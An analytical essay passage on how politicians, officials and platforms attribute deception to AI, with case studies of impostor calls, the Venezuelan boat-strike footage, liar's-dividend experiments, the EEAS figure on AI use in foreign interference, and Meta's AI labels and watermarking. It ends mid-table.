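The Verge suggests that some of the politicians may have blamed new technology to save face. The chair of a foreign affairs committee can warn allies about a sophisticated Kremlin attack, while being fooled by a man in make-up is embarrassing. But Kols had also heard from Volkov, who ought to recognise his own picture, that the picture was fake. I think Kols more likely made an honest mistake, though it also spared him embarrassment.

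The mistake affected how the Dutch broadcaster NOS guarded against another impostor. DutchNews.nl's *Navalny aide urges politicians to wise up to Kremlin’s use of deepfakes* (2021) reports that when NOS interviewed Volkov about the affair, a deepfake expert monitored the conversation to make sure he was real. An expert looking for traces of AI would have found none on an impostor wearing make-up. Calling Volkov back on a number already known to be his would have exposed either kind of impostor.

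The deepfake claim persisted after the correction. A week after The Verge's article, Russian Life's *What a Dud* (2021) still described the Latvian television interview as a deepfake. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which listed the Netanyahu videos as a hazard, still did so in late November 2026. Its entry, *European Politicians Deceived by Deepfake Impersonating Navalny's Chief of Staff* (2021), has a summary that was also written by an AI system, and it classes the calls as an "AI Incident", a case in which an AI system has actually caused harm.

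### The mayors and the false Klitschko

On 24 June 2022 Franziska Giffey, the mayor of Berlin, held a video call with a man she took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Her spokesperson told DW (*Vitali Klitschko fake tricks Berlin mayor*, 2022) that the first 15 minutes were completely unremarkable. The man asked how Berlin was coping with Ukrainian refugees. Giffey became suspicious when he asked for help with a gay pride parade in wartime Kyiv.

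He had also called other mayors. Vienna's mayor, Michael Ludwig, noticed nothing wrong and tweeted about the conversation. Budapest's mayor ended his call after some strangely provocative questions. Madrid's mayor, José Luis Martínez-Almeida, hung up after a few minutes, and his office told Fortune (2022) that it had filed a police complaint for impersonation. "Impersonation" was the safest word anyone chose, because it was accurate whether or not the caller had used AI.

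Giffey's office was bolder. It tweeted that nothing had indicated the call was not with a real person, and then concluded, "Apparently, it is a deepfake." In other words, it treated the realism of the pictures as a sign of advanced forgery. Realistic pictures are also what genuine footage provides, and the German journalist Daniel Laufer soon found some. Digital Watch's *European mayors fooled into calls with fake Kyiv mayor* describes his argument in two steps:

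1. The pictures from the call matched an earlier interview with Klitschko on YouTube.
2. A deepfake would have altered the frames, so they would no longer have matched.

The hoaxers had apparently re-edited the interview and played it to the mayors. According to Laufer, whose explanation the Duitsland Instituut reports, the recording could seem to answer questions because an interpreter relayed the conversation. The mayors were listening to the interpreter, so Klitschko's lips did not have to match the words.

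The South Tyrolean news site Stol.it, which identifies the source as an interview with the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon, also reports the opposing view that software altered the lip movements in real time. Laufer's argument is strong against a face swap, which would replace the whole face, but weaker against software that changes only the mouth, since Klitschko's clothes, posture and background would still match the interview. An interpreter would have made such software unnecessary, which is a good reason to think the hoaxers didn't use it, though it doesn't prove it.

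Human Rights Watch's *Fake Video Calls Aim to Harm Ukraine Refugees* (2022) uses the phrase "manipulated video footage", which is accurate whether or not the calls were deepfakes. By 21 July the German security company Perseus said in *Deep Fakes* (2022) that a Russian comedian duo was responsible and that a deepfake was unlikely. The description of the duo fits Vovan and Lexus.

Giffey's office made its mistake on the day of the call, when it had little information, and it hedged the claim with "apparently." But the claim also helped her. Fortune reported that she called deepfakes a tool of modern warfare, and it is less embarrassing for a mayor to be fooled by such a tool than by a YouTube clip and an interpreter.

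Months later, EUobserver's *Worse than 'deep fakes'* still had a picture caption about a "fake AI-generated Kyiv mayor", although the article itself attributed the deepfake theory to Giffey's office. By late November 2026, the OECD's monitor had not corrected its entry either. *Deepfake Klitschko Impersonation Deceives European Mayors* (2022) says that an "unknown actor" used "AI-powered deepfake technology". A count of early political deepfakes from this database will therefore include two cases that were probably a costume and a re-edited interview.

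### The boat off Venezuela

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean. Donald Trump and the Department of Defense each posted a video of the strike. Trump said it had killed 11 people, all gang members, but Gizmodo pointed out that nobody had confirmed any of this.

Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was lying to his own president with an AI video. His evidence was an answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to NewsNation's *Venezuelan official questions validity of recent US strike, citing AI*, the answer rated it "highly likely" that AI had created the footage. One reason it gave, quoted in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, was that the explosion looked like "a simplified, almost cartoonish animation".

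The post also contains a caveat, "While I cannot confirm with certainty the exact tools used". MercoPress' *Caracas claims video of exploding boat was AI-created* (2025) attributes this caveat to the minister, but it directly follows the chatbot's verdict and reads like part of the same answer. Ñáñez himself called the footage "a (thus proven) AI video", treating the chatbot's "highly likely" as proof.

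Even the chatbot's "highly likely" was very weak evidence, because the chatbot missed most of the unmarked fakes in NewsGuard's later test. Video of a small boat, filmed from a distance and compressed for social media, can also look crude without AI.

The interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated. On 3 September he said that Washington had "invented" the attack, as Ara reports, and questioned whether 11 people had been aboard. On the same day, according to Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025), he contradicted that claim by condemning the strike as an "illegal massacre".

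Journalists from the independent Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo checked the claim with relatives and neighbours in San Juan de Unare, a coastal village in the state of Sucre, who said that 11 local men had died when the boat was destroyed on its way to Trinidad and Tobago. Families posted names and photographs of the dead, and Airwars, which records civilian harm, archived a report in which the families reject the AI story. The report says the boat left on "Sunday, September 1", which must be wrong because that date was a Monday, but the error doesn't undermine the main point. The families had no reason to help Washington, yet they agreed with it that the boat and the deaths were real. Their account doesn't authenticate every frame of the video, but it removes the reason to think anyone needed to fake it.

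Ñáñez may have believed the chatbot. As a minister, though, he could have asked local officials whether a boat was missing, but the evidence he gave the public was a conversation with Gemini. Calling the strike a fabrication also let the government avoid awkward questions about what the boat was carrying and how it would respond to a foreign military killing its citizens.

The accusation spread abroad. The American outlet The Daily Beast's headline, *Trump Accused of Sharing Bogus Video of Deadly Drug Boat Strike*, accurately reported that an accusation had been made but did not indicate how weak it was. The families' account was also reported outside Venezuela, and the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian contrasted it directly with Cabello's claim.

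### Does blaming AI work?

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. The mayors and the Baltic politicians don't fit this description, because the calls really were a deception and they were wrong only about the method. The Venezuelan case is closer, although the footage showed somebody else's conduct.

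The main experiments are in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five, with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, and 3,467 watched it on video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Those making the false claim either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or accused political opponents of a smear.

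Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much their combined score on these questions changed, compared with when the politician stayed silent, in the two experiments that used both text and video. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
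|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| "My opponents are smearing me" | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

The effects on text reports of a scandal are quite large for a single short statement. In 2021, about 44% of people who read about the scandal with no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false claim in reply. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician.

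The lie mostly failed against video. One explanation is that people trust what they see, but the politician's claims also differed. In the text version he only had to deny a story, whereas in the video version he had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a bigger claim. The one success against video came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was presumably high. Also, only 8% of the participants in that experiment had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in 2021.

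It is also unclear how much more support a false claim of misinformation wins than an ordinary denial. In a separate text-only experiment with 2,996 people, the false claim gained 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology. A denial that did not mention fake news fell in between, and its difference from the false claim could easily be chance (p = 0.167). The experiments are good evidence that denial wins support, but weaker evidence that fear of fakes has made it more effective. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can eliminate the gain.

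The video result may be out of date, because the last data date from November 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany. Each watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, presented with an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

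Falsely claiming that the video was a deepfake led to higher leadership ratings than apologizing did. On a seven-point scale, the Texas Republican Dade Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the Connecticut Democrat Robin Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. Viewers who read the deepfake claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, although for Comey they were almost exactly at "undecided".

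The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schiff and colleagues compared the lie about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the apology may have caused some of the gap. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis points that way, since only about a sixth of the lie's total gain (0.20 of 1.22 points) came from viewers doubting the video. Most of their participants were students, and none could vote for either politician. Repeating the experiment with a politician who stays silent would show whether the lie itself works against video or only does better than an apology.

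In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) tested the effect of falsely discrediting a genuine video. They showed 788 Dutch people a real clip in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior EU official, argued for climate policy. Some also saw a forged fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. The deepfake label reduced credibility no more than the "inaccurate" label, and people found it less believable. Neither label changed people's views of the policy. The forged fact-checks worked best on people who thought climate change was urgent, who were also the most likely to agree with the video.

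All of these videos showed a person speaking, which is quite different from a distant boat exploding. Viewers can compare a politician with other footage of the same person, but they have nothing to compare the boat with. The dividend could well be larger for videos like the boat strike, but none of these experiments tested that.

Political loyalty affects these judgements even when the recording really is fake. In March 2024 the presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording on X in which General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, seemed to order an attack on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) treats it as a real deepfake. Most people who responded correctly distrusted it, but mainly for political reasons. The paper attributes 37% of the reactions to distrust of the source and 15.1% to support for the general or his army. People who reject a fake for political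 reasons would presumably reject an authentic recording of him just as quickly.

### An actor in San Francisco

American intelligence officials did not blame AI for a video that spread in 2024. In it, a woman claimed that Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president, had injured her in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. There is no evidence that the accident happened. The story appeared on the website of a supposed San Francisco news outlet that someone had set up days earlier, and Microsoft found that a troll farm with ties to the Kremlin had used an "on-screen actor" in the video, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

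On 23 September the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). The update reports that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than Iran or China, in text, images, audio and video. It mentions the Harris video separately, as an example of Russia's "less sophisticated means". That sentence is slightly ambiguous because it also covers content enhanced with AI. An official who briefed reporters that day resolved this by calling the clip a "staged video" and noting that not all the false content used AI, according to The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election* (2024).

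The agencies published no evidence for this judgement, so the public had to trust them. It is easier to believe because Microsoft had reached the same conclusion and the agencies gained nothing by it. Their whole update was about foreign powers using generative AI, and a video with millions of views would have been an excellent headline example of that. Connecticut Public (2024) quotes an official's summary: "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler."

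The distinction also matters to anyone who relies on detectors, because a perfect detector would have found no AI in the Harris video, and a reader could easily take that as a sign that the woman was telling the truth.

A month later officials were vaguer about another video, which made false allegations against Harris's running mate, Tim Walz. One account's post of the video drew more than 4.3 million views before it disappeared. Michigan Public reports that an intelligence official told reporters the video showed "several indicators of manipulation" consistent with Russian operations, and mentioned Russia's habit of staging videos in which someone speaks directly to the camera. The official clearly attributed the video to Russia, but "manipulation" could mean an AI-generated face, an edited recording or a performance by another actor.

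## AI use in official threat statistics: the EU figure of 27 per cent

American officials ranked Russia ahead of Iran and China for AI content in 2024 but gave no numbers. In March 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported that 27% of the influence incidents it had detected in 2025 involved AI, and that the number of such incidents had grown by 259% in a year. The EU calls these operations foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI).

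### The arithmetic

The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025 and recorded AI use in 147 of them, or 27.2%. It had recorded AI use in 41 incidents the year before, which makes the increase 259%, so both published percentages are correct.

When the EEAS launched its previous report in March 2025, the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'* put the total at more than 500 incidents between November 2023 and November 2024. On that total, AI featured in about 8% of incidents, and the share has since slightly more than tripled.

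| | Nov 2023 to Nov 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with AI | 41 | 147 | +259% |
| Incidents without AI | About 460 | 393 | About −15% |
| All incidents | More than 500 | 540 | At most +8% |
| Accounts, channels and websites | 38,000 | 10,500 | −72% |
| Posts and other items | Almost 70,000 | 43,000 | Down by more than a third |

The EEAS writes that attacks became more frequent and more intense in 2025, yet it recorded far fewer posts and channels than the year before (last two rows). Foreign operations probably did not shrink that much. More likely, the EEAS changed what it collected or what it treats as part of an incident, in which case the two years are not comparable.

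The fall in incidents without AI may reflect operators switching existing work to AI, or analysts recording AI in incidents where they would not have looked for it before.

In the foreword Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes that AI use in these incidents has "increased exponentially". Two figures can't show exponential growth, because it takes at least three to check whether the number multiplies by the same factor in each period. The 3.59-fold increase could not repeat for long in any case, since one more would put AI in 527 incidents in 2026, nearly all of them if the total stayed at 540. Kallas was probably using the word loosely to mean "a lot", which the figures do support. But she also calls AI-generated videos and images "the new norm", although the EEAS recorded no AI in 73% of the incidents.

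### What the EEAS counted

The 147 are incidents with "AI-related TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures, the field's term for an operator's methods). Elsewhere the EEAS describes them as incidents that used AI tools "to produce or distribute content", which is much broader than AI-generated content. That description covers an operator who writes a post by hand and uses software to translate it into ten languages, and arguably one who runs bots to share it.

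The EEAS's diagram of AI in FIMI includes bot accounts and high volumes of content that operators may have "simply copy/pasted", which needs no AI. It also includes "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web with text in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. AI is the target of these operations, and the operators may not use any themselves. The EEAS doesn't say whether its analysts counted all of these, and it doesn't list the techniques behind the 147.

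Such a list would matter because the total depends on which techniques analysts count. DISARM, a public catalogue of influence techniques that the EEAS cites for other categories, has separate codes for AI-written and machine-translated text, according to the DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0085.001*. Machine translation was free on the web long before ChatGPT. If analysts had counted only AI-written text in 2024 and both codes in 2025, the total would have risen even if operators had done nothing new.

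The figure is also hard to interpret because it counts incidents, which are deceptive actions made up of many items, on average 80 in 2025. One AI-made logo could be enough to put an incident among the 147. AI made 0.3% of the 43,000 items if each of those incidents contained a single AI-made item, and 27% if AI made everything in them and they were of average size. The published figure is compatible with both, so we can infer very little from it about how much foreign propaganda AI produces.

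### How analysts recognised AI

The report's three annexes cover sanctions, law enforcement and platform regulation. None explains how analysts established that an incident involved AI, and the EEAS gives no error rate. Without an error rate, nobody can correct the total the way researchers correct a detector's count of web pages.

The case studies show some of the evidence, which varies a lot. For Falsos Amigos, the network that passed off Chinese state broadcasts as independent news, the EEAS reports that error messages and AI prompts appeared on the websites. This is better evidence about the articles than Graphika's, which was only stylistic. The other signs are weaker because they indicate automation, which could be the work of a simple script. Some sites published unusually large amounts of text in a short time, and rewritten articles appeared almost simultaneously with the originals.

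Paperwall, another network of fake news sites that spreads Chinese state content, added 108 domains in 2025 and filled many of them with translated Russian articles. The EEAS suspects automation because the translations appeared within hours, read badly and sometimes still contained link text from the source, but it reports no clear evidence that the operators used large language models to translate. Whether Paperwall's incidents are among the 147 may therefore depend on whether machine translation without a large language model counts as "AI-related".

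A yes-or-no count also doesn't record uncertainty. In September 2025 TikTok acted against more than 13,000 fake accounts active around the Moldovan elections, and the EEAS describes their comments as "potentially AI-generated". An analyst classifying an incident with such comments has to choose yes or no, and readers of the total can't see how often analysts were unsure.

### Four ways to get from 41 to 147

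The number of incidents that the EEAS records as involving AI depends on more than how many operators use it. Leaving false positives aside,

recorded incidents = incidents that fit the definition × share that analysts examine for AI × share of those in which they recognise it

Each row of this table changes one thing between the two years and reproduces the published totals. All the other numbers are invented.

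| What changed | Incidents that fit the definition | Share examined for AI | Share recognised | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators used more AI | 82 → 294 | 100% | 50% | 41 → 147 |
| The definition grew to include machine translation | 82 → 294 | 100% | 50% | 41 → 147 |
| Analysts looked for AI more often | 294 in both years | 28% → 100% | 50% | 41 → 147 |
| Analysts got better at recognising AI | 294 in both years | 100% | 14% → 50% | 41 → 147 |

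Operators changed their behaviour only in the first row. The second row has the same numbers, but its extra 212 incidents would not have counted under the old definition.

Several things probably changed at once, and their effects multiply. If AI use, the breadth of the definition, analysts' attention and analysts' skill had each grown by 38%, the recorded total would have risen about 3.6-fold (1.38⁴ ≈ 3.6). That is roughly the headline increase of 259%, though AI use itself would have grown by only 38%.

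Some of the increase is surely real. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian network that posts fake videos imitating well-known news outlets, released more than 700 of them in 2025, and the EEAS reports that it and Storm-1516 had moved from generic AI voices to cloned ones. But the EEAS has also concentrated on monitoring known networks such as these two, and a team that monitors heavy users of AI will find a lot of AI use, especially if it monitors them closely.

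The EEAS could test these explanations fairly easily, because it stores every incident in the same machine-readable format. Two analysts could take 100 incidents from each year, shuffle them, and independently relabel them under one definition. If they still labelled about 8% of the older incidents as involving AI, a wider definition or closer attention could not explain the rise. If they labelled 20%, most of the rise would be due to how the EEAS counted.

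### What the count leaves out

In a disclaimer, the EEAS describes the incidents as a "selective, time-bound sample" and does not claim that the findings represent overall FIMI activity or trends. It doesn't monitor all regions or languages. X accounts for 88% of the items it recorded, partly because X's data are easier to get than other platforms'. If operators use AI mostly for TikTok videos, a sample drawn mostly from X will miss much of it.

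The count may also favour the clumsiest fakes. The EEAS writes that average viewers can easily recognise the AI videos of Storm-1516 and Overload as inauthentic, but that AI videos impersonating particular people are increasingly sophisticated and credible. Analysts will record the clumsy videos more reliably, so the count could fall as fakes improve, even if AI use grows.

For these reasons, the share of incidents in which operators used AI for any purpose is probably higher than 27%. Meta, which can see far more of what operators do on its own platforms, found some use of AI in every network in its latest threat report. The 259% figure is harder to judge, because a wider definition or closer attention would inflate it and more convincing fakes would deflate it.

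### Other counts and their denominators

Other organisations have published very different figures, largely because they divide by something else or don't divide at all.

Microsoft gives a count of AI use but no total from which to calculate a percentage. According to Klepper (2025), an Associated Press reporter, the company found more than 200 instances in July 2025 of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content, "more than double the number from July 2024". Zhou (2025) reports in *California Insider* that this was more than four times the July 2024 number. Both could be true, but a reader would guess that the 2024 number was a little under 100 from Klepper's story and a little under 50 from Zhou's.

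Both stories draw on the *Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025*, which covers trends from July 2024 to June 2025, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). The tally's latest month therefore falls just outside the period. Single months are also an unreliable basis for a trend, because one busy campaign or one diligent analyst can double a monthly total. Neither story specifies whether an "instance" is one picture, one post or one campaign.

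Meta's figure is much lower. In December 2024 the company announced that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during that year's major elections. The numerator covers only those topics, while the denominator seems to include every kind of fact-checked falsehood, from health scares to fake celebrity deaths. The result is therefore lower than AI's share of election misinformation, though nobody outside Meta can say by how much. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, and an AI picture counts only if they recognise it as AI-generated.

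Some academic researchers collect posts on X that users have marked as misleading in Community Notes, then pick out those whose notes mention AI. This produces thousands of examples with little effort, but it captures only what X's users notice and agree on. The notes can also be wrong, as with the genuine Netanyahu video, or late, as with the fake of the Burj Khalifa collapsing.

Even experts' categories can be hard to count. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that includes fact-checkers across Europe, publishes a monthly list of the five most widely circulated false stories. In EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026), one of the five is "AI generated content" about floods in Nepal and Tibet. Another is "Misleading or AI generated content" about Ukrainians taken to the front by force. The second label leaves it unclear whether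 AI was used, so AI's share of the list could be counted as one story or two.

| Count | What it counts | Out of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS, 2025 | Incidents with an AI-related method | 540 incidents it detected | 27% |
| Meta, 2024 elections | AI content on elections, politics and social topics | All misinformation that its partners rated | Under 1% |
| Meta, second half of 2026 | Influence networks with some AI | Networks in its threat report | 100% |
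| Chen and colleagues, 2024 election | Images that GPT-4o labelled AI-generated | Images in election posts on X | 12.3% |
| AFP, Iran war | False claims that used AI | More than 500 claims it had debunked | 20% to 25% |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | "Instances" of AI content by foreign adversaries | No total given | Over 200 |

Meta's two rows range from under 1% to 100%. They cover different years, and AI use has grown, but most of the gap comes from the units. One row counts a whole network as using AI if it has even one synthetic profile picture, while the other counts individual fact-checked posts.

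### How the figures change in retelling

Journalists and researchers rarely repeat the denominator, and small changes of wording can alter what a figure means. The changes to the EU figure were mostly minor. Odessa Journal's *Social media flooded as Russian and Chinese AI operations spike across Europe*, which relied on the Polish broadcaster TVP World, wrote that AI-based interference had "nearly tripled", apparently because someone read an increase of 259% as a multiplication by 2.59 instead of 3.59. The headline also placed the operations in Europe, but the EEAS counted incidents worldwide. Polskie Radio similarly described the 259% as an increase in campaigns "against the EU", although two of the three countries with the most incidents in 2025, Ukraine and Moldova, are not EU members.

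China Observers gave the correct numbers but described the 27% share as "a 259 percent increase from the previous year". The number of incidents rose by 259%, while the share rose by about 230%. China Observers also presented the figures as evidence of a "broader trend" across all threat actors, a use that the EEAS warns against in its disclaimer.

Microsoft's tally changed more. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the 200 instances in July were "more than double the cases recorded in 2024", which compares one month with a whole year. If the comparison were accurate, the monthly rate would have risen about 24-fold.

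The most striking change was to a figure from Taiwan. In April 2025 the National Security Bureau, the island's intelligence agency, sent parliament a report on Chinese influence operations. According to a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, *Taiwan says China using generative AI to ramp up disinformation* (2025), the report said that China was using generative AI to increase disinformation and that the bureau had detected more than half a million "controversial messages" so far that year. The story doesn't give the number of messages made by AI. The Taipei Times (2025) gave the total as more than 510,000, up 15% from 442,652 in an earlier first quarter.

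A "controversial message" need not involve AI, since people can spread such messages by hand. In 2024 the bureau's director-general, Tsai Ming-yen, told a parliamentary committee that staff and automated systems kept records of controversial content. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the example under discussion was a rumour the bureau had recorded, which claimed that a vice-presidential candidate had a secret boyfriend.

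AFP's *Taiwan says China using AI to spread 'controversial' posts* (2025) joined the two findings in its opening sentence, which said that China was increasingly using AI "to generate and spread" controversial messages. That wording is defensible because it doesn't imply that AI made all of them. Wang's *Generative Propaganda Explained* went further, saying that the bureau had "reportedly detected more than 500,000 AI-generated or manipulated posts", with links to Reuters and a Chinese-language CNA report. The words "or manipulated" could cover posts made without AI, but most readers will conclude that the bureau found half a million AI posts.

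The article summarises research that Wang co-wrote, based on interviews with Taiwanese journalists and fact-checkers around the 2024 election. The team had expected a flood of vicious deepfakes but found that people were using AI more subtly, for example to paraphrase the same post over and over. Wang knows the subject well and still merged the two findings, so anyone could do the same.

A year later the merged version appeared in a news report about the bureau itself. The Taipei Times (2026), citing the bureau's report, said the bureau had identified 860,000 "disputed messages", which "were produced using generative artificial intelligence (AI)" and spread by state media, trolls and content farms. Either the bureau now believes that AI produced all 860,000, an extraordinary finding that would need a description of the method, or the sentence is missing a word such as "some".

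Coverage of the bureau's totals has also contained an arithmetic error. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in January that disinformation had "doubled" in 2024, based on a rise from 1.329 million items to 2.159 million, which is an increase of 62%.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents also lists the 2025 Taiwan story as an "AI Incident" under the title *China's AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Taiwan* (2025). Its explanation for one of the news reports is that the article "explicitly states" that China is using generative AI. The classification therefore relies on a journalist's account of an official's claim. The claim may well be true, but the entry adds no evidence for it, so the OECD and the bureau are not independent sources.

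### Policies that rest on the figures

The EEAS presents its 2026 figures alongside a "Deterrence Playbook" that combines sanctions, law enforcement, platform regulation and public exposure. Few of these measures depend on how much AI the operators use. The EU has sanctioned about 150 people and organisations for FIMI under its measures on Ukraine's territorial integrity, 12 people under those on Belarus, and more than 50 people and organisations under those on Russia's destabilising activities. Those sanctioned include John Mark Dougan of CopyCop. Member states must agree unanimously on each name, and they rely on evidence about who did what, so the case against Dougan would be much the same if he had written every article without AI.

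The 27% figure also can't have influenced the European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025), the EU's plan for protecting democracy. The plan reached the Council, where the member states meet, on 12 November 2025, four months before the EEAS published the figure. The Shield seems to have influenced the EEAS instead, since the EEAS now describes its role as the operational "sword" that complements the Shield.

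A large and rising number is likely to matter most in budget decisions. The 2026 report ends with a call for sustained investment, on the grounds that the other side is spending more. It puts Russia's budget for state-controlled media at 146.3 billion roubles in 2026, about €1.56 billion and 7% more than in 2025. That total presumably includes a great deal of ordinary television for Russians, so it too measures something broader than foreign interference.

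Officials have a reasonable case for acting on incomplete counts. The operations are covert, so nobody will ever have a representative sample, and waiting for one would mean never acting. The EEAS argues that hostile actions without consequences risk becoming normal, and that patterns can be useful without exact totals. Its analysts saw Storm-1516 and Overload turn from Moldova to Armenia after the Moldovan vote in autumn 2025, so they could warn of what to expect before Armenia's election in June 2026. That forecast relied on a record of who was attacking whom and did not depend on how much AI was involved.

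The case is weaker when the decision concerns AI itself, such as how much to spend on detectors or whether to tighten the rules for AI companies. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where sixteen investigators and researchers concluded that measuring what AI has changed requires a reliable way to detect AI content and a baseline from before the change. The EEAS figure has a published baseline of 41, but no published detection method. Lai and colleagues also reviewed 86 papers on generative AI's harms to the information environment, and only nine claimed to measure any impact. They warn that policies made without measurement may miss the most serious problems or make things worse.

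They also note that most research on influence operations consists of unsystematic case studies, which makes a baseline hard to build. The EEAS has done better, with more than a thousand incidents from two years of reports, but it has no published rule for when an incident counts as involving AI.

A count of AI use is also a poor guide to which operations do the most harm. The EEAS finds that most AI content in 2025 was of low quality and attracted little genuine engagement. Of the networks it mapped, only Storm-1516 reached real public debates. Storm-1516 uses AI heavily, but better AI detectors would not have caught the hired influencers it increasingly relied on in 2025, or the footage of polling stations it produced by offline means for the Moldovan elections.

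## Labels that act on an attribution: Meta's "Made with AI" and the EU disclosure rules

A mistaken AI label affects a particular person's work, whereas a wrong total in a threat report seldom harms anyone in particular. In May 2024 Meta began adding the label "Made with AI" to pictures on its platforms, and photographers soon found it on photographs they had taken with a camera. According to *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, the former White House photographer Pete Souza found it on a picture of a basketball game that he had shot on film 40 years earlier. A YouTuber got the label after changing the colour of a background and adding a lens flare.

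Meta had adopted labels as a milder alternative to removing manipulated media, on the recommendation of its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions. To find AI content, the company relied on "industry standard" marks that AI tools write into files. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by PetaPixel, a photography news site, in which changing a "tiny speck" of a photograph with an AI tool was enough to trigger the label. It happened like this:

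1. A photographer opens a real photograph in Photoshop, Adobe's image editor, and removes a speck with generative fill, a tool that replaces a selected area with AI-made pixels.
2. Photoshop saves the picture with metadata, information stored in the file alongside the pixels, which records the use of a generative tool.
3. The photographer uploads the file to Instagram, and Meta's software finds the record.
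4. The software adds the "Made with AI" label, which the photographer can't remove.
5. Viewers conclude that AI made the whole picture.

Meta's software correctly found the record of a generative tool altering the file. The error was in the definition, because Meta applied the label "Made with AI" to a picture that someone had edited with an AI tool rather than generated with one. The industry's metadata vocabulary has separate codes for pictures that a model generated and pictures that combine a photograph with generated parts, so a file can carry the distinction that the label left out.

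Souza's picture may be an exception. He guessed that Adobe's cropping tool, or flattening the image before saving it, had triggered the label. If no generative tool had touched the picture, the editing software wrote a false record and the label was an ordinary false positive.

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". It admitted that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", in a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). The new wording was accurate for a retouched photograph, but viewers learned less from it about a fully generated picture unless they clicked the label. Meta still labelled the same images, and PetaPixel complained in *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) that photographers who used Photoshop got the same tag as people who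 had generated a picture from nothing.

In September 2024 Meta moved the label for edited images into the post's menu but left it visible on generated ones. This solved the photographers' problem, but a real photograph with an added missile strike also counts as edited, so its label is now hidden in the menu too.

Meta's advertising rules suggest why it is hard to label images by how much AI changed them. Meta labels advertisers' images that its own generative tools created or "significantly edited", while for other companies' tools the rule covers any image "created or edited" with AI. Meta can presumably see how much its own tools changed an image, but for other tools it has only the mark showing that AI was used.

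### Signed metadata and watermarks

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. A program that supports C2PA writes a record of what made the file and what edits followed. It also computes a hash of the content, a string of characters that changes if even one pixel changes, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate and recompute the hash. If both match, the holder of the key signed that record and nobody has changed the picture since.

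If an editing program wrongly records that someone used AI, the signature on that record is still valid. Metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot has none of the original picture's metadata, and many platforms strip metadata when users upload a picture.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID changes images, audio and video in ways that people can't perceive but a matching detector can find. Google designed these changes to survive compression and cropping, though heavy editing can destroy them.

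In text, the choice of words has to carry the mark. In a simplified version, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, and makes the model favour words that score 1. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because its author doesn't know the scores. Suppose that marked text averages 0.55. In a text of n words, chance moves the average by a typical amount of

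standard error = 0.5 ÷ √n

At 200 words, the standard error is 0.035, so the marked text is 1.4 standard errors above the ordinary average, and about one ordinary text in 13 would score as high by chance. At 2,000 words, the gap is 4.5 standard errors, and about one ordinary text in 250,000 would score as high. SynthID's real method uses many scores per word and so needs less text, but longer texts still give more reliable results. Paraphrasing or translating the text replaces the words and so removes the mark.

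| Result of the check | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
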